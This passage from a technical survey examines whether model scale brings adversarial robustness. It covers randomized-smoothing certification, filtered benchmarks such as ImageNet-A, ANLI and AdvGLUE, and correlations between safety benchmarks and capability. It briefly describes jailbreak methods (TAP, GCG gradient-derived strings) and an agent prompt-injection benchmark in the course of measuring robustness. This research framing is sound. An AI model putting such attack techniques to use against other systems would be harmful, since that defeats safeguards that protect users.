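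A tiny region of errors no longer matters much, because few of the noisy copies land in it. Suppose $f$ classifies a share $p>1/2$ of the noisy copies as "panda". An attacker then changes the input by $\delta$, which shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$. How far can this lower the share classified as "panda"?

It falls furthest if $f$ gives its wrong answers exactly where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst possible $f$ therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with all the wrong answers on the far side. Since its share of right answers is $p$, the boundary is at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original picture. After the attack, the distance is shorter by $\|\delta\|$, so the share of "panda" answers is

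$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as

$$\|\delta\|<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

No attack shorter than $R$ can change $g$'s answer. Since $p=1-\mu$, $R$ equals the distance in the flat-boundary formula. The expression that gave an upper limit on the distance from noisy copies to errors of $f$ now gives a lower limit on the distance from the clean picture to errors of $g$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from $p$ and $\sigma$ alone.

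If $\sigma=0.5$ and the base classifier recognises the panda in 90% of the noisy copies, the radius is $R=0.5\times1.28=0.64$. At 99% the radius is 1.16, and at 99.9% it is 1.55.

Researchers have to estimate $p$ by sampling. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies come out as "panda", they can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least about 0.89, which reduces the radius to 0.61. Sampling also limits the radius they can certify. Even if every copy comes out as "panda", they can certify a radius of only about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000. With 100,000 copies per picture, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026).

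The share of test pictures that $g$ classifies correctly with a radius of at least $\epsilon$ is its certified accuracy. Apart from the small chance of a sampling error, the true robust accuracy of $g$ must lie between this figure and its accuracy under any attack that stays within the budget:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;R_\epsilon(g)\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0. Their base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures.

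### Large pretrained models inside a smoothed classifier

The guarantee applies to a base classifier of any kind or size. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the guarantee depends only on the noise level, the radius and the probability of the answer under noise. A larger model can therefore get a larger guarantee only by being right more often on noisy copies of the input.

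Ordinary pretrained classifiers do badly at this because very noisy pictures look so different from their training data. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used the same approach with two large public models, neither of them trained to resist attacks. The denoiser was a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. The classifier was BEiT, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of 88.6%. The table shows certified accuracy for each noise level.

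| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the number of sampled copies limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and $\sigma=0.25$, the radius cannot exceed about 0.8. Papers usually quote the best figure in each column, which makes the method look better than any single classifier is. A user has to choose one noise level in advance, and at the level that protects against the largest changes, the classifier mislabels 40% of pictures even without an attack.

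Here, better average accuracy on changed data does produce a worst-case guarantee. Denoising leaves pictures slightly blurred or altered, so the classifier faces a synthetic shift. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset handled this shift better than a ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 63.0%, compared with 55.7% for the ResNet. But the gain depended on accuracy on this particular shift, and broad pretraining wasn't necessary to achieve it. After brief extra training on denoised pictures, the ResNet reached 63.8%.

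Later work has improved the results in different ways. *DensePure* (2022) uses the same two models but denoises each noisy copy 40 times and takes a vote. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train a single network to give noisy and clean versions of a picture similar encodings, so it needs no separate denoiser. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each picture. The rows below use the best noise level for each radius, except for Sun and colleagues, who report a single system.

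| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure* | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% | – |

The rows are only roughly comparable. *DensePure* reran the method of Carlini and colleagues and reports 74.0% at radius 0.5, about three points above the published figure. Lei and colleagues reran *DensePure* with a weaker classifier and only five votes, and it reached 38.4% at radius 1.0. Even with those changes, it took 52 minutes to certify a single picture, compared with 1 minute 41 seconds for their own largest model. That model scored 51.2% at radius 1.0, compared with 45.6% for their smaller one, and they expect further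 gains from more training compute.

A guarantee can also be made without averaging or sampling. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. If the correct class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it. Certified accuracy also improves with model size under this approach. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On all 1,000 classes, a model with two billion parameters reached 22.4%, with a clean accuracy of only 41.0%. The guarantee is exact, but accuracy is well below that of the best smoothed classifiers.

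### How small the guaranteed changes are

A radius of 1.0 covers an attack that changes one pixel value by 255 steps or a thousand values by 8 steps each. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 values, each can change by only 1/388, or about two thirds of a step. An attack that can change every value by up to 4/255 can have a length of up to 6.1 on an image of this size, about twice the largest radius in the table.

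More noise would not solve this. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, a radius of 6.1 requires $\sigma$ to be at least 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Blum, Dick and colleagues show in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that other kinds of noise have the same problem, because any noise that guarantees a fixed per-pixel budget for every base classifier must grow with the number of pixels until it obscures the picture. Kumar, Levine and colleagues prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the certifiable per-pixel budget shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

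These limits apply to methods that use only how often the base classifier is right under noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) points out that more information about the classifier could give better guarantees, although one such method was 100 times slower. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes another such method, which also measures accuracy under a second noise distribution and can certify radii that grow with $\sqrt{d}$.

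### Why accuracy on sketches gives no such guarantee

Smoothing works only if researchers measure accuracy over a known distribution around each picture, that distribution changes only a little when an attacker alters the picture, and the final answer comes from a vote over that distribution. A test on natural data such as ImageNet-Sketch meets none of these conditions.

An average over many pictures doesn't show how a model behaves around each one. Suppose a model gets 90% of noisy pictures right at $\sigma=0.5$, with one noisy copy per picture. It might recognise every picture in 90% of its noisy copies, in which case smoothing guarantees a radius of 0.64 for all of them. Or it might always recognise nine pictures in ten and never recognise the tenth, so that most pictures have a much larger radius and the rest have none. The average is 90% in both cases. A sketch collection doesn't sample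 the surroundings of any picture at all.

The proof depends on the second condition. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the attacker's change has a length of 0.5, the distributions of noisy copies before and after the attack overlap by about 62%, so the classifier can't be right on nearly all of one and wrong on nearly all of the other. Natural sketches have practically no overlap with the same sketches after an attacker adds a calculated pattern, even an invisible one, so a model could classify every natural sketch correctly and every attacked one wrongly. No theorem comparable to the one for Gaussian noise is known for natural datasets, so high effective robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to attack. Smoothing also requires accuracy on noisy pictures, whereas CLIP's gains came on sketches and other renditions.

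In one simpler case, a low enough average error rate rules out a successful attack. If an attacker has only 20 equally weighted options for a picture, as with a group of 20 video frames, an error rate below 1 in 20 across those options means that none of them works. The same reasoning applies in principle to a budget of 4/255 per pixel value, but the error rate would have to be below one divided by a number with more than 140,000 digits.

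## Tests called adversarial that involve no search against the model

Accuracy on a fixed set of inputs is weak evidence of robustness to attack, however hard the inputs are. Yet researchers call several fixed sets "adversarial", usually because the inputs once fooled some other model. The table arranges robustness tests by how much their inputs depend on the model under test, with an example of each kind. The only example not already discussed is AdvGLUE, a set of English sentences that researchers altered to fool older language models.

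| Kind of test | Example | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shift | ImageNet-Sketch | The model recognises most sketches like these |
| Corruption | ImageNet-C | It copes with these kinds of damage on average |
| Inputs selected because an older model failed on them | ImageNet-A | It avoids many of the older model's mistakes |
| Stored attacks on older models | AdvGLUE | Changes that fooled the older models mostly don't fool it |
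| Attacks transferred from a substitute | Changes calculated on a ResNet-152 and tried on CLIP | An attacker who has only that substitute mostly fails |
| Attack on the model itself | PGD against plain CLIP | This particular search mostly fails |
| Adaptive attack on model and defence | Lure against ATAC | This search mostly fails even with knowledge of the defence |

Only the last two rows involve a search against the model under test. Of the other tests, a transferred attack comes closest to this, because testers can choose a substitute model that resembles the target.

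The rows are not in order of difficulty. In the tests by Wang, Jia and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 scored far higher under a transferred attack than on ImageNet-A, which involves no attack on the model. Its low score on ImageNet-A comes from how the pictures were chosen.

### How ImageNet-A was made

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs. They picked 200 ImageNet classes that a classifier should easily tell apart, such as Persian cats and candles, and downloaded pictures of them from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. Two ResNet-50s then classified ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They also kept at most 15 pictures for any one misclassification, and chose clear examples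 from the remainder by hand.

Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after filtering with the two networks, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 went into ImageNet-A. The full dataset has 7,500 pictures, and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

The two networks used to filter the images score zero by construction. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, so the images are hard for other networks too. Changes unrelated to attacks raised the score. A ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, scored 28.2%. An adversarially trained model scored 1.68%, slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet-50, though it should have scored higher if "natural adversarial examples" tested resistance to attack.

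### The knee

Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary accuracy on the same classes and found a "knee" at the ResNet-50. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. On test sets not filtered this way, early models lost less accuracy, but later models recovered it more slowly.

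A simple calculation reproduces this shape. Let the filtering network have accuracy $a_0$ on ordinary pictures and another model have accuracy $a$. Suppose their mistakes are nested, so that the more accurate of the two is right wherever the other one is. On the pictures that the filtering network got wrong, the other model's accuracy is then

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{a-a_0}{1-a_0}\right).$$

If $a_0$ is 90%, a model with 88% ordinary accuracy scores 0% on the filtered pictures and a model with 92% scores 20%. Every point above 90% is worth ten points on the filtered set. Ordinary classifiers do score around 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of these 200 classes, so the steep climb is roughly what filtering alone would produce. (The formula is only a guide, because the pictures came from other websites and went through several further rounds of selection.)

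The result depends heavily on one model's mistakes being nested within another's. A model with 88% ordinary accuracy would also score 88% on the filtered pictures if its mistakes were unrelated to the filtering network's. The near-chance scores of weaker models therefore show that ImageNet models largely make the same mistakes, as Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded.

ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. CLIP learned from different pictures and presumably makes some different mistakes, so its score on ImageNet-A reflects how it differs from a ResNet-50 as well as how much better it is. This is another reason to discount its 74-point lead over a ResNet-101.

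In results from Wang, Jia and colleagues, CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-A depended on which models it was compared with. CLIP had a large lead among the ResNets, but among the transformers the standard models were ahead by 1 or 2 points. Those standard transformers were 15 to 17 points more accurate on ImageNet, so CLIP's score on ImageNet-A was still high for its ImageNet accuracy. But we can't tell how much of that comes from greater ability and how much from making different mistakes than the ResNet-50. Someone could find out by building a second set from photographs that CLIP gets wrong. CLIP would then score near zero, and the ResNet-50 would probably get some of them right.

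### The same effect in language

Taori and colleagues point to a similar episode with SWAG, a set of questions about everyday situations that its makers had filtered to be hard for the models of the time. When SWAG came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, Google's language model BERT scored 86%.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the effect of the filter directly. They used 18 language models in turn to filter four datasets, removing examples that simple classifiers built on each model's encodings could easily classify, and ranked all 18 on what was left. When the filter shared a model's pretrained base, that model dropped several places, except for the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and none rose. The ranking of the other models also changed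 from filter to filter. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on a dataset where most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering.

Filtering also favoured examples whose labels human annotators had disagreed about. Ambiguous or wrong labels may therefore explain part of a low score on a filtered set. Checking the ImageNet-A images by hand should have reduced this problem but may not have removed it.

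The closest counterpart to ImageNet-A in language is ANLI, introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). It tests natural language inference, the task of reading a passage and judging whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. To build the dataset, human writers were given a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a statement that a model would misjudge. They saw the model's probabilities after each attempt, and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. For example, one passage explained that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. A writer submitted the statement that melee weapons are good for both ranged and hand-to-hand combat, and the model judged it correct.

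People did search for ANLI's examples, but they searched against BERT in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the next two. For every later model, ANLI is a static test. BERT scores 0.0% on the first round by design. RoBERTa, trained on the same ordinary data, scored 47.6% on that round, where guessing would give about 33%. The RoBERTa groups scored about 20% on the rounds that targeted them. Nie and colleagues wanted researchers to keep repeating the procedure against new models so that the test would keep changing, but most later users have only run the stored examples.

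AdvGLUE contains actual attacks. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The methods included swapping words for synonyms, introducing typos and adding irrelevant text. In one example, adding a meaningless web link to the end of a question changed the model's answer. Each automatic attack on single words was calculated against one of three targets (BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models) and kept only if it also fooled the other two.

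About 90% of the altered sentences generated for AdvGLUE were unusable because the change had altered the meaning or confused human readers too. Filtering left 4,978 examples. The changes were designed for BERT and RoBERTa, but ELECTRA, a strong language model of the time, averaged only 41.69 on AdvGLUE, compared with 93.16 on GLUE. This shows that attacks on one model often work on another. However, a newer model that scores well on AdvGLUE has only withstood changes designed for BERT and RoBERTa.

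### What correlates with general ability

If static tests mostly reward better models, their scores should closely follow general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely they do for many safety benchmarks, including those above. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart worked on both this study and ImageNet-A.

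For language models, they first compute a capabilities score. They run $m$ models on $b$ ordinary benchmarks, twelve in this case, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The results go into an $m\times b$ table $B$, and they rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. Then they find the first principal component, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total:

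$$\text{capabilities score}_i=(B\cdot \mathrm{PC}_1)_i.$$

Among 26 chat models, a single capabilities score accounts for 70.8% of the variation in benchmark results. For image classifiers, the score is ImageNet accuracy.

Ren and colleagues then rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, where higher always means safer, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if they are reversed. Among the chat models, the average correlation between two ordinary capability benchmarks is 67.5%. They call anything below 40% low.

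| Test | How the inputs arise | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Selected by ResNet-50 failures | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Written to fool BERT and RoBERTa | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Stored attacks, mostly on BERT and RoBERTa | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Stored attacks on newer models | 45.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Same templates for every model | −31.4% |
| TAP jailbreaks | Transferred from other models | −42.8% |
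| GCG jailbreaks | Transferred from other models | −28.4% |
| PGD on ImageNet, 8/255 | Calculated on each model | −41.8% |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a chat model carry out a request it would normally refuse. In TAP, another language model writes the prompt, while GCG adds a string of text calculated from a model's gradients.

The ImageNet-A figure is what we would expect from the knee. If mistakes are nested, a model's score on the filtered pictures depends only on its ordinary accuracy, so the two rankings must agree above the knee. AdvGLUE is more surprising, because the unaltered GLUE tasks have a correlation of 61.7%, so adding the attacks made no real difference. AdvGLUE++, whose attacks were made on models closer to the ones tested, has a lower correlation. That would make sense if stored attacks become ordinary hard questions for newer models, although two datasets aren't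 enough to establish this.

### Problems with the negative correlations

Ren and colleagues suggest that static adversarial tests are more open to safetywashing than dynamic attacks, which are made for the model under test. The high correlations are good evidence that static tests are open to safetywashing. The negative correlations are harder to interpret, and they don't show that larger models are easier to attack.

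The −41.8% for gradient attacks on ImageNet comes from 63 adversarially trained models. According to the study's appendix, 51 of these are versions of four ResNets, trained with different perturbation budgets. Training with a larger budget usually makes a network more robust and less accurate on clean images. A group of models that differ mainly in this budget will therefore tend to show a negative correlation even if scale has no effect.

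Using ordinary models wouldn't have solved the problem, since nearly all of them score zero against an attack with a budget of 8/255 and so can't be ranked. The 97.9% for ImageNet-A comes from a different group of 63 models, most of which had no adversarial training. Comparing the two figures directly is misleading because both the tests and the models differ.

The three jailbreak sets are static too, because the researchers didn't calculate any of the attacks on the chat model under test. Being static therefore can't explain why ANLI has a correlation of 81.5% and TAP has one of −42.8%. A more likely reason is that a model succeeds on ANLI by answering correctly, which more capable models do more often, whereas it succeeds on the jailbreak tests by not producing anything harmful, which a weak model can do simply because it is incompetent.

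The results without any attack support this explanation. When Ren and colleagues made the harmful requests directly, the correlation was −18.2% for chat models and −65.5% for base models, which have had no chat training. Since base models have mostly not been taught to refuse, the less capable ones probably did better because they couldn't give a useful answer.

The sample is also small. With 26 independent models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±39% to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only TAP's is. The models aren't independent either, as eight of them are different sizes of the same Qwen model. The results on the three jailbreak sets also aren't three separate findings. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the three sets of scores clearly correlate.

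### Newer models

All the models that Ren and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison since. The closest study is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which looked at tool-using agents and tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It gives more reason to distrust small samples. Two of the safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

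The correlations also depended on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, one of their tests, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but accuracy on the safe records alone had a correlation of only 0.16. Another test, InjecAgent, measures whether agents resist prewritten malicious instructions hidden in material they read. The published scores of 18 models imply a correlation of about 0.3 between this resistance and accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. This correlation is positive, unlike the jailbreak figures from 2024, but with so few models it could be due to chance.

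*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions widely used to measure bias, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had found much the same for part of BBQ, so their broader warning that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures has held up on newer models. Neither of the newer studies covers image classifiers.

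### Where static tests are useful

Static tests take little compute, and anyone with the inputs can repeat them. Every model also gets the same inputs, so one model can't look better just because its testers used a weaker attack. The results for CLIP defences showed that such differences in attack strength are a serious problem when researchers compare robust accuracy.

These tests are also the right ones when nobody is attacking the model. An app that identifies dragonflies will receive awkward photographs like those in ImageNet-A, and its users will care how many it gets right. By looking through such pictures, Hendrycks and colleagues also learned things about why networks fail that a search for tiny pixel changes would not have revealed. Their classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and they labelled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and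 a fox squirrel.

Stored tests go out of date. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) rewrote older safety prompts in a more modern form and found that models did worse on average. The largest drops were mostly among models that already complied more often. Regular updates help, but every model still gets the same new prompts.

For security, a bad result on a static test is more informative than a good one. If stored attacks fool a model, an attacker can reuse them, so ELECTRA's score of 41.69 on AdvGLUE showed that it was vulnerable. A score of 90 would not have shown what an attacker could do by searching for new attacks on ELECTRA itself.

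## The argument from scale to robustness, premise by premise

People who expect larger models to resist attack often rely on a short argument, whether or not they spell it out:

1. Larger pretrained models do better under distribution shift.
2. A model that does better under distribution shift is more robust.
3. A more robust model resists attack better.
4. Therefore, scale brings resistance to attack.

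The argument uses "robust" in two senses, which philosophers call equivocation. The second line is true by definition only if "robust" means accurate on changed data, and the third only if it means accurate when an attacker searches for a bad input. Each line sounds reasonable on its own, and the argument looks valid because the same word appears in both.

Sticking to one meaning doesn't help. If "robust" means accurate under shift, the third line becomes a factual claim that models which handle shift better also resist attack better. If it means resistant to attack, the second line becomes that same factual claim. Either way, the argument needs an extra premise. In the earlier notation, for a pretrained model $f$ and a larger one $f'$,

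$$A_Q(f')>A_Q(f)\;\Longrightarrow\;R_\epsilon(f')>R_\epsilon(f).$$

The premise could support a forecast even if it were only a strong tendency, but the evidence for even a tendency is poor. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and resistance to attack. Attacks of size 2/255 reduced the accuracy of OpenCLIP's ViT-g/14 to 0.0%.

Robust accuracy may be too blunt a measure here, because it would hide slow progress if every ordinary model scores zero. The size of the smallest change that fools a model can reveal such progress. In the tests by Wang, Jia and colleagues, its median was larger for CLIP's ResNet-50x16 than for the much smaller ResNet-50. Part of that difference may come from higher clean accuracy, however, and even the larger median was only about an eighth of the smallest step an image file can record. The extra premise might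 therefore be true in a weak form that is no use against an attacker.

The narrower premise that scale improves accuracy on noisy inputs has better support. One could then argue that a smoothed classifier turns this accuracy into resistance to small adversarial perturbations. That argument doesn't equivocate, but good results on sketches don't support it.

### "Robust" in the CLIP and ViT-22B papers

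In the introduction to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues write that zero-shot CLIP models are "much more robust than equivalent accuracy supervised ImageNet models". They don't specify the kind of robustness, so someone who read only the introduction could easily think the claim included attacks. The caption of the main plot adds "to distribution shift", and the experiments behind the claim test the models on the seven natural shifts.

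Radford and colleagues don't attribute the gain to model size either. They suggest that high effective robustness comes from using as little training data specific to the test's distribution as possible. When they fitted classifiers to CLIP's encodings with between 1 and 128 labelled ImageNet pictures per class, effective robustness decreased as they used more pictures.

The CLIP paper also acknowledges that CLIP did badly on handwritten digits, where a simple classifier working on raw pixels did better. CLIP's training set contained almost no similar images. The paper concludes that CLIP "does little to address the underlying problem of brittle generalization". CLIP instead relies on its training data being so varied that every test will look familiar, which the paper calls a naive assumption. That assumption is especially unsafe when there is an attacker, who can make inputs that don't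 occur on the internet. The paper's introduction is loosely worded, but the paper doesn't claim that CLIP resists attack.

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) makes a more direct claim, listing "improved robustness" among the benefits of scale in its abstract. The researchers trained ViT-22B, a vision transformer with about 22 billion weights, on roughly 4 billion labelled pictures. The table compares it with two smaller models. For each model, the researchers left the pretrained network unchanged and fitted a simple classifier on top.

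| Model | Weights | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14 | 1.8 billion | 88.98% | 69.55% | 91.74% | 78.79% |
| ViT-e/14 | 3.9 billion | 89.26% | 71.54% | 94.33% | 81.56% |
| ViT-22B | 21.7 billion | 89.51% | 74.30% | 94.27% | 83.80% |

These figures support the first line of the argument, at least for plain accuracy, but they support it less well for effective robustness. Djolonga and colleagues write that larger models improve on unfamiliar data "in line with the improvements on ImageNet". Much of the gain therefore comes from being better classifiers generally. ObjectNet is an exception at the largest model sizes. Between ViT-e and ViT-22B, accuracy rose by a quarter of a point on ImageNet but by almost three points on ObjectNet.

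The researchers also tested ViT-22B on ImageNet-C, where it scored 83.7%, compared with 70.1% for the much smaller ViT-L/32. They also compared its decisions with people's on pictures that have the shape of one object and the texture of another. People go by the shape 96% of the time, one version of ViT-22B did so 87% of the time, and most image models do so only 20–30% of the time. None of these tests involves an attack. "Improved robustness" is a fair description of the results as long as readers take it to mean robustness to shift and corruption.

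ViT-22B relies on shape almost as much as people do, so attacking it would be a good test of the idea that adversarial examples come from missing concepts.

### ChatGPT on stored attacks

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) asks whether large models are "all we need for robustness". It defines the two kinds of robustness separately and correctly, using the worst-case formula from Mądry and colleagues for adversarial robustness.

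Their experiments don't measure that quantity. They tested ChatGPT and nine other language models on 576 existing examples from AdvGLUE and 1,200 from the third round of ANLI, but didn't search for inputs that would fool ChatGPT. The other half of the study used product reviews and medical diagnosis questions as unfamiliar data, so both halves tested the models on fixed examples.

The reported "attack success rate" appears to be a plain error rate. ChatGPT's 39.9% on film reviews, for example, matches 59 mistakes in 148 reviews. ANLI has no unaltered versions of its statements, so researchers can't check whether a model was right before the attack. The table gives some of the scores, where lower is better.

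| Model | Weights, as listed | Film reviews | Question pairs | ANLI, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| DeBERTa-L | 0.4 billion | 66.9% | 39.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 48.7% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Flan-T5-L | 11 billion | 40.5% | 59.0% | 68.6% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 48.7% | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 39.9% | 18.0% | 55.3% |

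ChatGPT did best on all six adversarial sets, including the three not shown. But size isn't the whole explanation, because BLOOM is about as large and did no better than guessing. BLOOM and GPT-J also have identical scores on all six sets, although BLOOM is almost thirty times larger. Perhaps both gave the same answer to every question in a set. If so, they scored poorly because they couldn't do the task in this format, and their scores have nothing to do with the attacks.

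The study's weakness is therefore in the measurement, and its conclusions are careful. Wang, Hu and colleagues write that adversarial attack "remains a major threat" and that training may never cover every possible adversarial input. They also doubt that their test data was unfamiliar to ChatGPT, which had probably seen similar material because product reviews and medical questions are common online. The experiments can't show that ChatGPT resists attack better than the other models, but a reader could still take its lead as evidence that it does.

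### A scaling law for "adversarial robustness"

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, come closest to the full argument. They tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures, and report that attack success falls steadily as models and datasets grow. Their six types of "attack" are:

- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
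- geometric masks laid over the picture, inspired by the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots
- a second, more adjustable family of masks
- manipulations using objects from the COCO picture collection
- the corruptions in ImageNet-C
- the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R

None of these six involves searching for inputs that fool the model under test. In the terms used here, ImageNet-R is a natural shift and the other five are synthetic shifts. The phrase "attack success rate" fits ImageNet-R especially badly, because a painting of a fox has no unattacked original. For sets without originals, the researchers estimated the rate from the relative drop in accuracy compared with a similar set of ordinary pictures.

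Zimmerli and colleagues use a wider definition because they emphasise "semantic validity over bounded perturbations", meaning that a person should still recognise the object, however much the pixels change. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter, for instance, only needs human viewers to understand it. To check that their masks met this condition, they asked six people to classify masked pictures from ten classes. The participants' average accuracy stayed above 93% even with the most opaque mask, while the best models in the comparison reached about 87%.

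This is a good reason to drop the perturbation budget, but not the search. The person with the banned picture can try several masks and keep whichever works. Suppose that ten masks each fool a model on 10% of pictures. If all ten fool it on the same pictures, an attacker who tries every mask also succeeds 10% of the time. If no two masks fool it on the same picture, the attacker always succeeds. The average success rate over masks is 10% in both cases.

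With $x$ as the number of weights, the fitted relationship for model size is

$$\text{attack success rate}=141.18-13.39\,\log_{10}x,$$

in percentage points. Each tenfold increase in model size therefore lowers the rate by 13.4 points. The corresponding figure for training data is 3.2 points. Large models usually train on large datasets, however, and the two had a correlation of 0.59 in this sample. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of model size was 12.5 points and that of data only 0.46. So "scale" here mostly means model size, and more pictures made little difference by themselves.

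The kind of training images seems to have mattered more than the number. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3% and was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as many images from the web.

The line can't continue indefinitely, because it reaches zero at about 35 billion weights. That doesn't mean a model of that size would be impossible to fool. The sample includes CLIP models with the ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 architectures, and when Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked CLIP models with those architectures, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

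Zimmerli and colleagues state their threat model and, in their conclusion, call for gradient-based attacks to test whether the trends hold. Their results are useful evidence about average accuracy on altered and unusual images. But in the title and abstract they present those results as adversarial robustness, which will mislead readers who know the term from work on PGD or AutoAttack.

### How common the mistake is

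None of the four papers argues all the way from better performance under shift to resistance against an attacker who searches for failures, so outright conflation is rarer here than warnings about it might suggest. Two use "robust" without qualification but name their tests, one measures a worst case with stored examples and then draws a cautious conclusion, and one calls a set of average-case tests adversarial. Four well-known or relevant papers are not a random sample, so we can't infer from them how often the mistake occurs elsewhere. They do show that it can arise without anyone making a false statement, when readers combine a headline from one paper with a definition from another.

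Some participants in debates about scale clearly distinguish robustness to distribution shift from robustness to attack. They point to plots of accuracy under natural shift, where models trained on more data lie above the trend line and CLIP lies far above it. On the corresponding plots for adversarial perturbations, most models trained on more data do worse than expected, and adversarial training helps much more. A defender of scale can reply that these models are small and that larger ones might behave differently. That is possible, but these results are no evidence that larger models will succeed.

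### Scale combined with adversarial training

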